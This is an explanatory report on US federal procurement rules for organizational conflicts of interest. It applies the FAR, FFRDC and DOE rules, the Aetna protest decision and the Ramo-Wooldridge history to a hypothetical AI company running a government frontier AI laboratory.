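# Organizational conflict of interest rules and AI companies that run government labs

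## Organizational conflicts of interest and government labs run by contractors

A company has an organizational conflict of interest when its other interests could bias its work for the US government or give it an unfair advantage in competing for a government contract. A consulting firm that grades bids for an agency has such a conflict if its sister company is one of the bidders. So does an engineering firm that writes the specification for a machine it would also like to sell. The main rules are in *Subpart 9.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook that executive agencies follow when they buy goods and services. The contracting officer, the federal official with authority to award and administer a contract, must look for conflicts early and deal with the significant ones before award.

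The rules are decades older than the AI industry. They are relevant to it because AI companies now sell models to agencies and supply them to government laboratories. A company that sold models to the government and also ran a government AI lab would have a stake in many decisions both as a seller and as the lab's operator.

Separate rules cover an employee's personal conflicts of interest. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 3.11* defines such a conflict as a financial interest, personal activity or relationship that could impair an employee's ability to act impartially and in the government's best interest. The definition covers contractor employees who help an agency with its purchasing, for example by writing requirements or evaluating proposals. An engineer who scores bids while negotiating for a job with one of the bidders has a personal conflict. The contractor must screen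 its staff for such interests, and it can usually solve the problem by giving the task to someone else. An organizational conflict remains after a change of staff because the interest belongs to the company, which gains or loses by what its employees report even if they are all honest and own no stock.

Subpart 9.5 rests on two principles. The first is to keep a contractor out of conflicting roles that might bias its judgment, since the government would then pay for advice that favors the adviser's own interests. The second is to prevent unfair competitive advantage, which harms rival bidders directly and also harms the government if good firms stop bidding. Not every advantage is unfair. A company that has worked for an agency before will often know its needs better than a newcomer. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a proposal by the Defense Department, the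 General Services Administration and NASA to rewrite the conflict rules, calls this a "natural advantage" and states that it does not by itself amount to a conflict.

### The three kinds of conflict

Procurement lawyers sort organizational conflicts into three kinds, and Subpart 9.5 has an example that fits each.

- Biased ground rules: a company helps set the requirements or selection criteria for a contract that it or an affiliate could win. An agency hires a company to define the performance characteristics of the rocket fuels it plans to buy, and that company may not then win the contract to develop or produce the fuels.
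- Impaired objectivity: a company's own interests could distort the advice or judgment it gives the government. A contractor that helps a regulator process license applications should not work as a consultant to the applicants at the same time, or for a reasonable period afterwards.
- Unequal access to information: a company's government work gives it non-public information that helps it win another contract and that its competitors lack. A company that studies lasers for an agency may see the proprietary research of other firms in the field, so its contract must forbid it to use that research in supplying lasers.

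The three categories come from a 1995 decision of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency of Congress that audits federal programs and hears protests from companies that have lost a contract. Their names do not appear in Subpart 9.5, but Congress used them in a 2022 statute that ordered new conflict rules.

### The Aetna decision

The 1995 case was Aetna Government Health Plans, published as GAO's *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995). OCHAMPUS was the office that bought health care for military retirees and service members' dependents. It wanted a company to manage that care in California and Hawaii under a contract worth more than $2.5 billion, and it relied heavily on a consulting firm, Lewin-VHI. About five of the firm's employees helped draft the request for proposals, devised the method for estimating each bidder's costs, and did most of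 the cost evaluation.

Revised proposals were due in April 1994. Less than four weeks before the deadline, one bidder, QualMed, opened talks with Value Behavioral Health, which would manage mental health services as a subcontractor for about $183 million. Value Health wholly owned both Value Behavioral Health and Lewin-VHI. QualMed told the agency that it could bid without this partner if the link was a problem. The agency replied that an acceptable plan to mitigate the conflict would be enough.

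Value Health's outside lawyer supplied the plan, which walled off the Lewin-VHI evaluators from their sister company and kept their pay independent of the result. The agency's lawyer approved it without checking the facts, several of which were wrong or missing. The plan did not mention the $183 million. It stated that the sister companies shared no officers, though they had the same corporate secretary, and it omitted that their boards shared three of their four members. Lewin-VHI gave up scoring one part of the mental health proposals to another consultant. Its staff then challenged that consultant's scores as "devil's advocates" in meetings at Lewin-VHI's offices, and some of the scores changed. The agency's formula ultimately put another bidder, Foundation, ahead of QualMed by less than 0.2 percent, but officials treated this as a tie and chose QualMed.

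Aetna and Foundation protested, and GAO agreed with them. It set aside two of the three kinds of conflict because nobody alleged that Lewin-VHI had passed on information, and the firm had essentially finished its work on the solicitation before it learned of its sister company's deal. The third kind, impaired objectivity, applied because Lewin-VHI's evaluation could decide whether its sister company got the subcontract. GAO found no evidence that the evaluators had favored anyone, but held that none was needed. The FAR's definition covers a company that is "unable or potentially unable" to give impartial advice, and GAO presumes harm once the facts establish such a conflict and nobody has resolved it.

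GAO also found that the wall between the companies did not justify upholding the award. It said such a wall may resolve unequal access to information but is "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity, which comes from what the organization stands to gain. GAO recommended that the agency end QualMed's contract and, if otherwise appropriate, give the work to Foundation.

GAO accepted that agencies should avoid or mitigate a conflict where they can, but it judged that this one could not be mitigated because the subcontract was large, Lewin-VHI's role was dominant and the cost evaluation was largely subjective. In 1992 the same agency had approved a similar plan for Lewin-VHI when another sister company stood to sell less than $3 million of software and services. GAO called that stake de minimis (too small to matter). The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how much money is at stake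 and how much discretion the evaluator has.

### Government labs and their operators

The US government owns a number of laboratories that it hires universities, nonprofits or companies to run. The operator employs the scientists and manages the site. The Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the nuclear weapons laboratories and much of the country's physics research, hires these operators through management and operating contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6* defines these contracts as agreements to operate, maintain or support, on the government's behalf, a government-owned or government-controlled establishment for research, development, special production or testing. The establishment must be devoted wholly or mainly to one or more of the agency's major programs.

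The same subpart lists criteria for identifying such a contract. The work is long-term, closely tied to the agency's mission, and "wholly or at least substantially separate from the contractor's other business". The government also keeps an unusually close relationship with the operator on matters like safety, security and cost. Because the government often has trouble replacing an operator once work begins, contracting officers should take "extraordinary steps" before award to assure themselves, among other things, that organizational conflicts of interest are "adequately covered".

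GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2024) reports that DOE committed about $36.7 billion to these contracts in fiscal year 2023, or 79 percent of all the money it committed to contracts that year.

Most of the DOE laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is a lab or institute that a contractor runs under a long-term relationship with a sponsoring agency, while a management and operating contract is a kind of agreement. Both terms can apply to the same lab. The Department of Energy's contract with the operator of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, describes the lab as an FFRDC under a management and operating contract.

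*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Gallo 2026), counts 41 FFRDCs as of February 2026, sponsored or co-sponsored by 12 federal agencies. DOE sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. Twenty-six are research and development laboratories, and the rest do policy studies or systems engineering. The federal government funded over $31 billion of research and development at the centers in fiscal year 2024, which was 17 percent of all federally funded research and development, up from 5 percent in 1953.

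The model dates from the Second World War, when the government wanted scientists quickly and found its own hiring rules too rigid. Flexibility is still one of the main reasons for using it, since many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's staff. Another is continuity, since a first contract can last up to five years and the agency can renew it for up to five years at a time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

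The third reason is trust. An FFRDC can get access to more government and supplier data than an ordinary contractor, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, the FAR requires it to act objectively and independently, be free from organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. Critics have long argued that private firms could now do much of this work. The Defense Business Board, an advisory panel of business leaders that Gallo quotes, partly agreed in 2016 but said that avoiding conflicts of interest was one sound reason to keep using FFRDCs. A lab whose operator had serious conflicts would lose that part of its justification.

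### Firm A and the Lab

In this hypothetical example, Firm A sells frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to federal agencies, and Firms B and C sell competing models. Firm A then wins a five-year contract to run the Lab, a government-owned frontier AI facility set up like the DOE laboratories. The Lab trains models on government computers, tests commercial models, including those of all three firms, and advises agencies on what to buy.

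If an agency asks the Lab what its next AI system should be able to do, the Lab might describe something that fits Firm A's product, which would be an example of biased ground rules. When the Lab tests models, Firm A's employees grade their own company's work and that of its competitors. This conflict is more direct than Lewin-VHI's, which concerned a sister company's share of someone else's bid. To test models properly, the Lab may also need to see much non-public material from Firms B and C and the plans of agencies that intend to buy, all of which would be useful to Firm A's sales staff.

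A commercial operator is not unusual for a government lab. Honeywell International owns the company that runs Sandia National Laboratories, and a Leidos subsidiary runs the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research. Firm A's position is harder because its main product is the same thing that the Lab builds, tests and recommends. Its work for the Lab seems unlikely to be "substantially separate" from the rest of its business without a deliberate arrangement to separate the two.

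### How far the case is from present fact

No AI developer appears in the published lists of lab operators. The list in Gallo's report covers all 41 FFRDCs as of February 2026. The operators are mostly universities, nonprofits such as Battelle, MITRE and RAND, and joint ventures among them, with a few industrial and engineering companies. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), dated July 7, lists no AI developer among the operators and parent companies for 24 management and operating contracts. Sixteen of these contracts are for FFRDC laboratories and eight are for other sites, such as the Pantex weapons plant and the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The contracts for Argonne and Lawrence Livermore were due to end on September 30, 2026, so the operators of those two labs may have changed since. A government lab that was neither an FFRDC nor a DOE site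 would not be on either list.

AI companies supply models to the DOE labs and work with the scientists there. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with DOE in December 2025, but the memorandum does not give OpenAI a lab to run. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes it as a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, with specific projects left to follow-on agreements.

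Some of the collaboration was already under way. OpenAI had put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories could share them. More than 1,000 scientists at nine DOE labs had tried out frontier models in a joint event and given feedback to help shape later systems. OpenAI had also worked with Los Alamos on ways to measure how safely scientists can use AI models in a biology laboratory. This project comes closest to the invented case, since a model developer helped a government lab design tests for the kind of product it sells. But OpenAI is a supplier and research partner at Los Alamos, not its operator. Triad National Security, which belongs to Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M, runs the lab and answers to the government for its work.

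AI developers and the government both have reasons to go further. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the labs hold decades of scientific data and can produce more by simulation, while AI developers are short of high-quality training data. The government is short of suitable computers. In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that Los Alamos could run the company's o3 model securely because Venado was already in place, and called this "the exception". He asked for more computing capacity dedicated to national security work and available under government control.

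The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an institution much like the Lab. The Commerce Department would sponsor a new FFRDC to evaluate AI models, study their security risks and help write procurement guidelines for federal agencies. One argument for the proposal is that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The proposed lab would do less model training than the invented one because it could run most of its evaluations on models built by others. The federation wants it to be independent of commercial interests but leaves it to the Commerce Department to find an organization to manage it.

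## Which conflict rules would bind an AI company running a government lab

Firm A's contract to run the Lab would be subject to Subpart 9.5 of the FAR and to any new rules the government writes to implement a 2022 statute on conflicts. If the Lab were an FFRDC, another section of the FAR would also apply. If DOE sponsored the Lab, DOE's supplement to the FAR would apply too. Most of these rules bind officials, so Firm A's duties would come mainly from the terms officials put into its contract.

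### The 2022 Act

Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act in December 2022. The Act ordered the FAR Council, the senior procurement officials who maintain the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), to write new conflict rules. It set no conflict standards itself, as Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025) notes.

According to the Federal Register notice of January 2025, Congress wanted the FAR to define the three kinds of conflict and give examples of relationships that may cause them. The FAR must also offer agencies adaptable standard contract terms, including ones that make contractors disclose possible conflicts and ones that limit their future contracts. Contracting officers may consider professional standards that already bind a company. This would probably help an accounting firm more than Firm A, because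 AI developers have no common professional code on independence.

One example in the notice is again a consultant that works for both a regulator and a company it regulates. If the Lab advised a regulator of AI models, the conflict would be more direct, because Firm A would itself be one of the regulated companies.

The new rules were due in June 2024, 18 months after enactment. On July 20, 2026, four senators from both parties wrote to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy that the FAR Council had still not finished them, and asked for a timetable (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026). Until the rules are final, the Act puts no direct duty on Firm A.

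### Subpart 9.5

Subpart 9.5 is therefore still the main rule. It has stayed basically the same since the 1960s, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, and much of the guidance on it comes from bid protest decisions like Aetna.

The subpart covers contracts with companies and nonprofits for any kind of purchase, except purchases that fall under a separate conflict statute for a particular agency. It identifies some work as especially likely to cause conflicts, including consulting, management support and technical evaluation, and the Lab would do at least two of these.

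A conflict can affect the current contract or a later one. The contracting officer for the Lab would have to ask whether Firm A's model sales could bias the Lab's work, and whether running the Lab could give Firm A an advantage in selling models afterwards.

Before the agency asks for bids, the contracting officer looks for possible conflicts in the planned work, with help from lawyers and technical specialists. If a conflict may be significant, the officer sends the head of the contracting activity, who runs the purchasing office, a recommendation for resolving it. The solicitation then describes the conflict and the agency's proposed restriction. Before awarding the contract, the officer must avoid, neutralize or mitigate any significant potential conflicts.

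If Firm A won the competition, the contracting officer would have to award it the contract unless it had a conflict of interest that nobody could avoid or mitigate. Before withholding the contract, the officer would give Firm A the reasons and a reasonable chance to respond. The agency could still award the contract under a waiver, which needs written approval from the agency head or a delegate no lower than the head of the contracting activity.

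A lot depends on which conflicts the contracting officer considers "significant". The officer must also avoid unnecessary delay and paperwork, and needs to document this judgment formally only when there is a substantive issue. Subpart 9.5 has no standard clause that requires every bidder to disclose its conflicts. If the agency overlooked a conflict, Firm A's contract might contain no term about it.

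### The rule for FFRDCs

Section 35.017 of the FAR would apply if the sponsoring agency made the Lab an FFRDC. It requires an FFRDC to be "free from organizational conflicts of interest". Read literally, this is stricter than Subpart 9.5, which lets an agency reduce a conflict without eliminating it.

But the same section allows an industrial firm to run an FFRDC, either as an autonomous organization or as an identifiable separate unit of a parent company. A commercial parent is evidently not a disqualifying conflict in itself, and Honeywell's role at Sandia fits that reading. The sponsor would have to decide whether the Lab was separate enough from Firm A's model business to count as free from conflicts, and section 35.017 provides no test for this.

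Under the same section, the government does not intend an FFRDC to use its privileged information or facilities to compete with private companies, and the sponsor must bar it from competing with them for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. The sponsor does not have to extend this ban to the parent company or its other subsidiaries. The Lab therefore could not bid to supply a model to an agency, but Firm A's sales division could, unless another term in the contract prevented it.

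Before renewing the arrangement, the sponsor must review whether the center is still needed and how well it has kept its objectivity and independence. For the Lab, this review would come at least every five years.

### DOE's supplement

DOE's supplement to the FAR requires a conflict-of-interest clause in every management and operating contract. The department's standard clause is meant to prevent a contractor's other interests from biasing its work and to prevent the contractor from gaining an unfair competitive advantage through the contract. For a lab operator, the clause must also limit dealings between the parent company and the staff who run the site.

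DOE's rule would be Firm A's most direct obligation. It requires conflict terms in the contract and leaves only their details open, whereas Subpart 9.5 lets the contracting officer decide whether a contract needs any.

The supplement would not apply if another department sponsored the Lab, as Commerce would under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal. Commerce could copy DOE's restraints on dealings with a parent company, but DOE's rule would not require it to.

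### The January 2025 proposal

The Defense Department and two other agencies issued the proposal on January 15, 2025, as FAR Case 2023-006. They had proposed an earlier rewrite of the conflict rules in 2011 but withdrew it in 2021 because so much time had passed.

The proposal would move the rules on organizational conflicts of interest from Subpart 9.5 to a new Subpart 3.12. Part 9 covers contractor qualifications, while Part 3 covers improper business practices and already contains the rules on employees' personal conflicts. The proposal would also rename Part 3 "Business Ethics and Conflicts of Interest".

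The FAR would define the three kinds of conflict for the first time, and the definitions would cover affiliates. A company would have a biased ground rules conflict if it or its affiliate had, or might have, "materially influenced" the requirements or selection procedures for another contract while working for the government, even unintentionally. If Firm A ran the Lab through a subsidiary, the subsidiary's advice would count against Firm A when it bid.

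The definition of unequal access to information refers to information that the government provided. It is unclear whether this would cover technical details of their models that Firms B and C might give the Lab directly for testing. The answer might depend on whether the details passed through an agency first.

Disclosure would change the most. The proposal has standard wording for two solicitation provisions and three contract clauses. Where the work might cause a conflict, a bidder would have to disclose all relevant information about it, including any limits on future contracting that already applied to the bidder. It would also have to explain how it planned to deal with the conflict and update its answers if the facts changed. Under a separate clause, the contractor would have to promptly disclose any conflict that arose or was discovered after award, and the agency could end the contract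 in some circumstances. Firm A might launch several new products during a five-year lab contract, so the duty to disclose after award could matter more than the disclosure in its bid.

Contracting officers would need hard facts, not just suspicion, to find a conflict. They could deal with one in several ways, including accepting some risk of impaired objectivity. They would have to consider conflicts when awarding a contract and again with each order under it. When an agency ordered directly from a contract that another agency had negotiated, the ordering agency would have this duty. Agencies often buy software this way, so the duty could fall on many separate offices that bought Firm A's models.

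### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The proposal is still not law. Three months after it was published, an executive order of April 15, 2025 began a rewrite of the whole FAR, known as the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul. The FAR Council posted substitute text for each part, and agencies adopted it through class deviations, which let an agency depart from the codified FAR for a class of contracts.

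The overhaul changed little in Subpart 9.5. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9*, instructed General Services Administration purchasing staff to use the new Part 9 from November 3, 2025, and described the changes to Subpart 9.5 as plain-language edits. *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications*, a comparison of the old and new wording by the law firm Schwabe, shows that the subpart still has sections running from its scope to its examples.

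The new Part 3 did not take up the January 2025 proposal (FAR Case 2023-006). Bradley (2025), in *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06*, told the Commerce Department's procurement officials that later policy would deal with it, and Schwabe (2025) reported that the FAR Council had left it to a separate rulemaking. Koses and Bradley both list the 2022 Act among the statutory requirements that the new Part 9 retains, even though the definitions and standard clauses that Congress ordered were still only a proposal.

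In June 2026 the government began to turn the substitute text into permanent regulation when OMB, the White House budget office, announced the first of three packages of proposed rules. The package included Part 3, which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Friday Flash 06.26.2026* (2026) lists under its old title, "Improper Business Practices and Personal Conflicts of Interest". This suggests that the FAR Council was still keeping organizational conflicts out of Part 3.

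The second package followed on September 18 and proposed changes to three of the FAR parts that matter most to the Lab. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, it covers Part 9, Part 17, which contains the rules on management and operating contracts, and Part 35, which contains the rules on FFRDCs. Comments were due by October 19, and the FAR Council gave no date for final rules.

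For now, a contracting officer would use the overhaul's version of these parts if the agency had adopted it, as nearly all agencies have. Otherwise, the officer would use the codified text. The January 2025 proposal is not binding, but an agency could use its wording in the Lab contract.

### Agreements outside the FAR

The FAR governs purchases of goods and services by contract. AI companies also deal with the government in other ways, and Subpart 9.5 does not automatically apply to those dealings.

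Congress lets certain agencies use other transaction agreements instead of procurement contracts, mainly for research and prototypes. In 2025 the Pentagon used them for AI prototype awards, including agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic worth up to $200 million each. The contracting duties in Subpart 9.5 do not apply to these agreements because they are not procurement contracts, but an agency can still negotiate conflict terms.

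If an agency chose a company competitively to build a prototype and the prototype succeeds, the agency can award that company a production contract without another competition. Subpart 9.5 would apply to the production contract if it were an ordinary FAR contract, but by then the agency would already have chosen its supplier, and a biased requirement could have skewed that choice at the prototype stage.

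Cooperative research and development agreements are also outside Subpart 9.5, and the statute that authorizes them distinguishes them from procurement contracts. They let a federal lab and a company share staff, equipment and intellectual property, but the lab cannot pay the company. Labs run by contractors can sign them, so some of Firm A's employees could be negotiating for the Lab and others for Firm A. DOE's standard technology transfer clause addresses this by requiring lab operators to have procedures for avoiding organizational conflicts.

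Under a memorandum of understanding like OpenAI's with DOE, the government buys nothing, so Subpart 9.5 does not apply to it either. The conflict rules for any follow-on agreement would depend on that agreement's form.

Purchases by the Lab itself are a less obvious gap. The operator of a DOE site buys goods and services under a purchasing system that DOE approves. The department does not treat these purchases as federal procurements, so the FAR does not apply to them directly. Instead, DOE's contracting officer must make sure that the operator's subcontracting policies guard against bias and unfair advantage.

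All these agreements still matter when Firm A seeks a FAR contract, because the FAR defines a conflict in terms of a company's "other activities or relationships", whatever their legal form. A $200 million prototype agreement would give Firm A a financial interest in how the Lab rated its models, and the contracting officer for the Lab would have to consider it. But Subpart 9.5 does not require the official who awards the prototype agreement to consider Firm A's role at the Lab.

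### Sales of commercial models

Subpart 9.5 covers commercial purchases too, but the January 2025 proposal would exempt many of them. The proposed rules would not apply to purchases below the simplified acquisition threshold (generally $350,000 since October 2025) or to purchases of commercial products, which are broadly the kinds of product private customers also buy. For subcontracts, the exemption would cover commercial services as well as commercial products.

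The difference between a product and a service could matter for AI. A license to run a copy of a model on an agency's own computers looks like a product. Internet access to a model on Firm A's computers looks more like a service, and the rules might still cover a direct sale of that access. Firm A could therefore sell the same model both ways and face conflict rules on only one of the sales.

Suppose the Lab helps an agency plan an AI system, and the agency then buys a license for Firm A's standard model. If the model is a commercial product, the contracting officer for that purchase would have no duty under the new subpart to ask whether the Lab's advice had favored the model. The Lab contract would have to provide the protection, for example through a limitation on future contracting that barred Firm A from purchases the Lab had helped plan. The Lab's contracting officer would have to foresee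 the problem, perhaps years before the agency knew what it wanted to buy.

The exemption would not cover the Lab contract itself, which is a large contract for services. Firm A would still have to disclose any commercial sales that could cause a conflict when it bids for that contract.

The exemption for commercial subcontracts matters more if Firm A does not run the Lab. The proposal's three contract clauses would apply to subcontractors whose work raised a conflict, but not to those selling commercial products or services. If a university ran the Lab and bought access to Firm A's models, Firm A would not have to accept the clauses, even if it also helped the Lab design tests, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos.

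### The rules for each of Firm A's dealings

The table assumes that DOE sponsors the Lab as an FFRDC.

| Firm A's dealing | Does Subpart 9.5 apply now? | Other limits | Under the January 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the Lab | Yes. The contracting officer must resolve significant conflicts before award. | Section 35.017 and DOE's compulsory conflict clause | Covered, with disclosure before and after award |
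| Selling models to agencies | Yes, if the agency buys under a FAR contract | Any limitation on future contracting in the Lab contract | Exempt if the model is a commercial product or the purchase is below the threshold; a larger sale of a commercial service may be covered |
| Prototype agreement (other transaction) | No, though the agreement counts as an outside interest when Firm A bids to run the Lab | Terms that the agency negotiates, and any restriction in the Lab contract broad enough to cover it | Still outside; a later FAR contract would be covered unless exempt |
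| Cooperative research agreement with the Lab | No | The operator's conflict procedures under DOE's technology transfer clause | Still outside |
| Subcontract to supply the Lab | Not directly, because the operator is the buyer | DOE's conflict clause and the operator's approved purchasing rules | The new clauses would not pass down to a commercial subcontract, but would still bind Firm A as operator |

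## How an operator could bias the government's purchases (biased ground rules)

Firm A could bias an agency's purchase before the agency asks anyone for bids. First, the Lab writes or helps write technical material for the agency, such as a specification, a test or a work statement (which describes what a contractor must do or supply). The agency then bases a purchase on that material. Finally, Firm A or an affiliate bids, and its product fits the requirement well because people who knew the product helped write the requirement.

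This bias doesn't require bad intent. Engineers tend to think a good system is one that works like the systems they have built, and they may know little about rival designs that would do the job another way. The agency can then score the bids fairly and still favor Firm A, because the requirement itself suits Firm A's product. The bias is also hard to detect, because a requirement that suits one bidder can look like one that suits the agency.

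### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Air Force's missiles

The rules against this kind of conflict grew out of the Air Force's first intercontinental missile program. In 1954 the Air Force chose the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation to coordinate the program's many contractors. The scientists Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had founded the company a year earlier with money from Thompson Products, a maker of car and aircraft parts. *The Legacy of TRW and Space Park* (Hromas, 2008) describes the agreement as a contract for "Systems Engineering and Technical Direction", a phrase still in the FAR. Thomas Taverney, a former vice commander of Air Force Space Command, wrote in a SpaceNews essay that the company's engineers looked for gaps between the parts that different contractors were building.

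Ramo-Wooldridge accepted a ban on making hardware for the missiles. Without the ban, the company could have advised the Air Force on what hardware to buy and then sold that hardware itself. But the ban was narrow enough that the company's other divisions still developed electronics, and its missile unit, which became Space Technology Laboratories in 1957, built the Pioneer 1 spacecraft that NASA launched in 1958.

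On October 31, 1958, Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products to form the company later known as TRW. Space Technology Laboratories remained a separate subsidiary with its own board. Hromas records that the other Ramo-Wooldridge divisions moved to a new site in 1959, partly to keep the businesses apart. But Space Technology Laboratories, the Air Force's technical adviser, now belonged to a large manufacturer. Other contractors had to show their designs to a company that might compete with them, and members of Congress objected. In September 1959 the House Government Operations Committee recommended turning Space Technology Laboratories into a nonprofit institution.

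The Air Force instead split it. The nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, founded on June 4, 1960, took over much of the advisory work and about 1,700 of the laboratories' 3,680 employees. TRW kept the rest, including some of the systems engineering, and later bid for satellite contracts.

A ban like the one on Ramo-Wooldridge's missile hardware would cost Firm A much more, because it would cover frontier models, Firm A's main product. Ramo-Wooldridge was a new company with other things to sell when it gave up missile hardware. The case also suggests that a separate board and separate premises may not satisfy rivals or Congress when the parent company sells in the same market.

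### From the 1963 rules to the FAR

The Defense Department turned this experience into general rules. In April 1962 the Bell Report, a report to President Kennedy on research contracting, called for clearer standards on conflicts of interest for organizations as well as individuals. The department issued its standards in June 1963 as Directive 5500.10, which barred a company that directed the engineering of a system from supplying it and put similar limits on companies that wrote specifications or work statements.

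The Pentagon later added these rules to its procurement regulation, and the FAR applied them to both defense and civilian agencies when it took effect in 1984. The two main sections today are 9.505-1 and 9.505-2. Schwabe's comparison shows that the recent overhaul kept both almost word for word.

### Directing a system and then supplying it

The missile program's hardware ban continues in FAR's *9.505-1 Providing systems engineering and technical direction* (2026). A company may not supply a system, or any major part of it, if it did the systems engineering and technical direction without also being responsible overall for developing, integrating or producing the system. It also may not work as a subcontractor or consultant to the supplier. The section sets no end date for the ban.

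The ban applies only to companies that do a wide range of work. Systems engineering means doing "substantially all" of these activities: determining specifications, resolving interface problems, developing test requirements, evaluating test data and supervising design. Technical direction means doing substantially all of another group: developing work statements, determining parameters, directing other contractors' operations and resolving technical controversies. The ban exists because a company with this much influence could make decisions that favor its own products.

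Suppose an agency is building an AI system to process visa applications, and it asks the Lab to oversee the companies doing the work. If the Lab performs nearly all of the activities listed in section 9.505-1, Firm A cannot supply the model, because the model is surely a major component. If the Lab only develops the tests and studies the results, the section probably does not apply.

A company with overall responsibility for the system is exempt because the agency has hired it to deliver the whole system. The agency knows the company is a supplier and can weigh its technical opinions accordingly. The Lab would be in a different position because agencies would come to it for neutral advice.

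### Writing specifications and work statements

FAR's *9.505-2 Preparing specifications or work statements* bars a company that writes complete specifications for nondevelopmental items (roughly, products that already exist) from supplying those items in the competition that follows, even as a subcontractor. The ban lasts for a reasonable period, at least as long as the initial production contract.

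This ban has two exceptions besides the one for development work. A company may give the government specifications or data about its own product on request. Companies acting as representatives of their industry may also help agencies with specifications, as long as government officials supervise and control the work.

Vendors help shape the terms on which agencies buy AI. Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reported that contractors had until August 3 to comment on the General Services Administration's draft rules for buying large language models. Firm A could comment like any other vendor, and officials would know it was representing its own interests. They might be less skeptical of a draft from the Lab because it came from a government laboratory.

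The ban for work statements reaches further. It covers a company that merely assists in preparing one, or that provides material leading "directly, predictably, and without delay" to one. The company may not then supply the system, its major components or the services, unless one of these exceptions applies:

- it is the sole source;
- it took part in the development and design work;
- more than one contractor helped to prepare the work statement.

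Two of these exceptions could cause trouble at the Lab. Read literally, the exception for work statements prepared by more than one contractor would let Firm A bid even if the Lab wrote everything about the model and another contractor wrote only a few pages on staff training. Under the sole-source exception, a work statement biased enough that only Firm A could meet it might exempt Firm A by making it the sole source.

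A contracting officer does not have to accept either result. Subpart 9.5 says that conflicts may arise in situations its specific sections do not cover, and it instructs officers to use common sense and examine the facts of each purchase. To be certain, an officer could add a limitation on future contracting to the Lab contract and omit these two exceptions from it.

### Would the exception for development work cover Firm A?

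The exception for development and design work matters most to Firm A because it builds AI systems. The FAR explains that agencies normally choose the firms that have done the most advanced work in a field, and that those firms will naturally design around what they already know. They can often start production earlier than others, which benefits the government, and the government may also have paid for the development. The developer has a competitive advantage, but the FAR calls it "an unavoidable one that is not considered unfair" and imposes no ban.

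Firm A could reasonably argue that this describes the Lab. The government would presumably have hired Firm A because it was among the best developers of frontier models. Its engineers would design around their prior knowledge, as the FAR expects. The Lab trains models with public money on government computers, and if one of those models turned out well, Firm A could probably put it into service sooner than Firm B. A ban would make the agency start again with a supplier that knew less. It might also deter every leading developer from running the Lab, leaving the government with a weaker operator.

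The wording also helps Firm A, because the exception for work statements requires only that the company "participated in the development and design work" and sets no minimum amount of participation.

The argument against exempting Firm A depends on what the agency is buying. If the agency hires the Lab to design a system and then buys that system, Firm A has taken part in its development. If the agency hires the Lab to write a test and then buys a commercial model, the Lab has developed only the test. Firm A did develop its commercial model, but that cannot be enough to qualify, because most manufacturers have developed their own products. Nearly any company could then write a work statement around its own product and claim the exemption, which would leave the ban covering almost nothing.

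The advantage Firm A gets from giving the advice is also not "unavoidable", because the government could have chosen another operator. An agency that needs a new kind of aircraft has to hire someone to design it, and the designer will know more about it than anyone else. But an agency that needs advice on buying a model can get it from a university or a nonprofit that sells no models.

The second argument seems better for most of the Lab's advisory work. The exception fits much better when the Lab has built the system itself. Suppose the Lab designs a model to analyze satellite images, and the agency then seeks a company to produce a version for daily use. Firm A's knowledge of the design is the kind of advantage the FAR accepts. Even then, the case is more complicated if the Lab is an FFRDC, because Firm A would benefit from development done in a lab whose special access to data depends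 on its independence.

The contracting officer could avoid much of this argument by listing in the contract which of the Lab's tasks are development and which are advice, and by barring Firm A from purchases that grow out of the advice. Some projects would still be hard to classify, since a team that designs a model usually also designs its tests.

### The stricter rule for major weapons

The Air Force's 1960 arrangement lasted about three decades. In Taverney's account in SpaceNews, budget pressure after the Cold War led the government to have prime contractors integrate the space systems they were building. Larger contractors bought independent engineering firms, and TRW itself became part of Northrop Grumman in 2002. Taverney blames the loss of independent engineering for severe cost overruns and delays. The essay argues against budget cuts to such work and does not try to separate this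 cause from others, so it is better evidence of what experienced officers believed than of what caused the overruns and delays.

The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 addressed conflicts of interest in the largest weapons programs. The current rule under that statute is in DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026), which defense contracting officers have used since February 17, 2026. The rule covers "systems engineering and technical assistance", a broader category than the one in section 9.505-1, which includes work such as deriving requirements, assessing technology, estimating costs, determining specifications and developing tests. The Lab might do any of these tasks for a weapons program that used AI.

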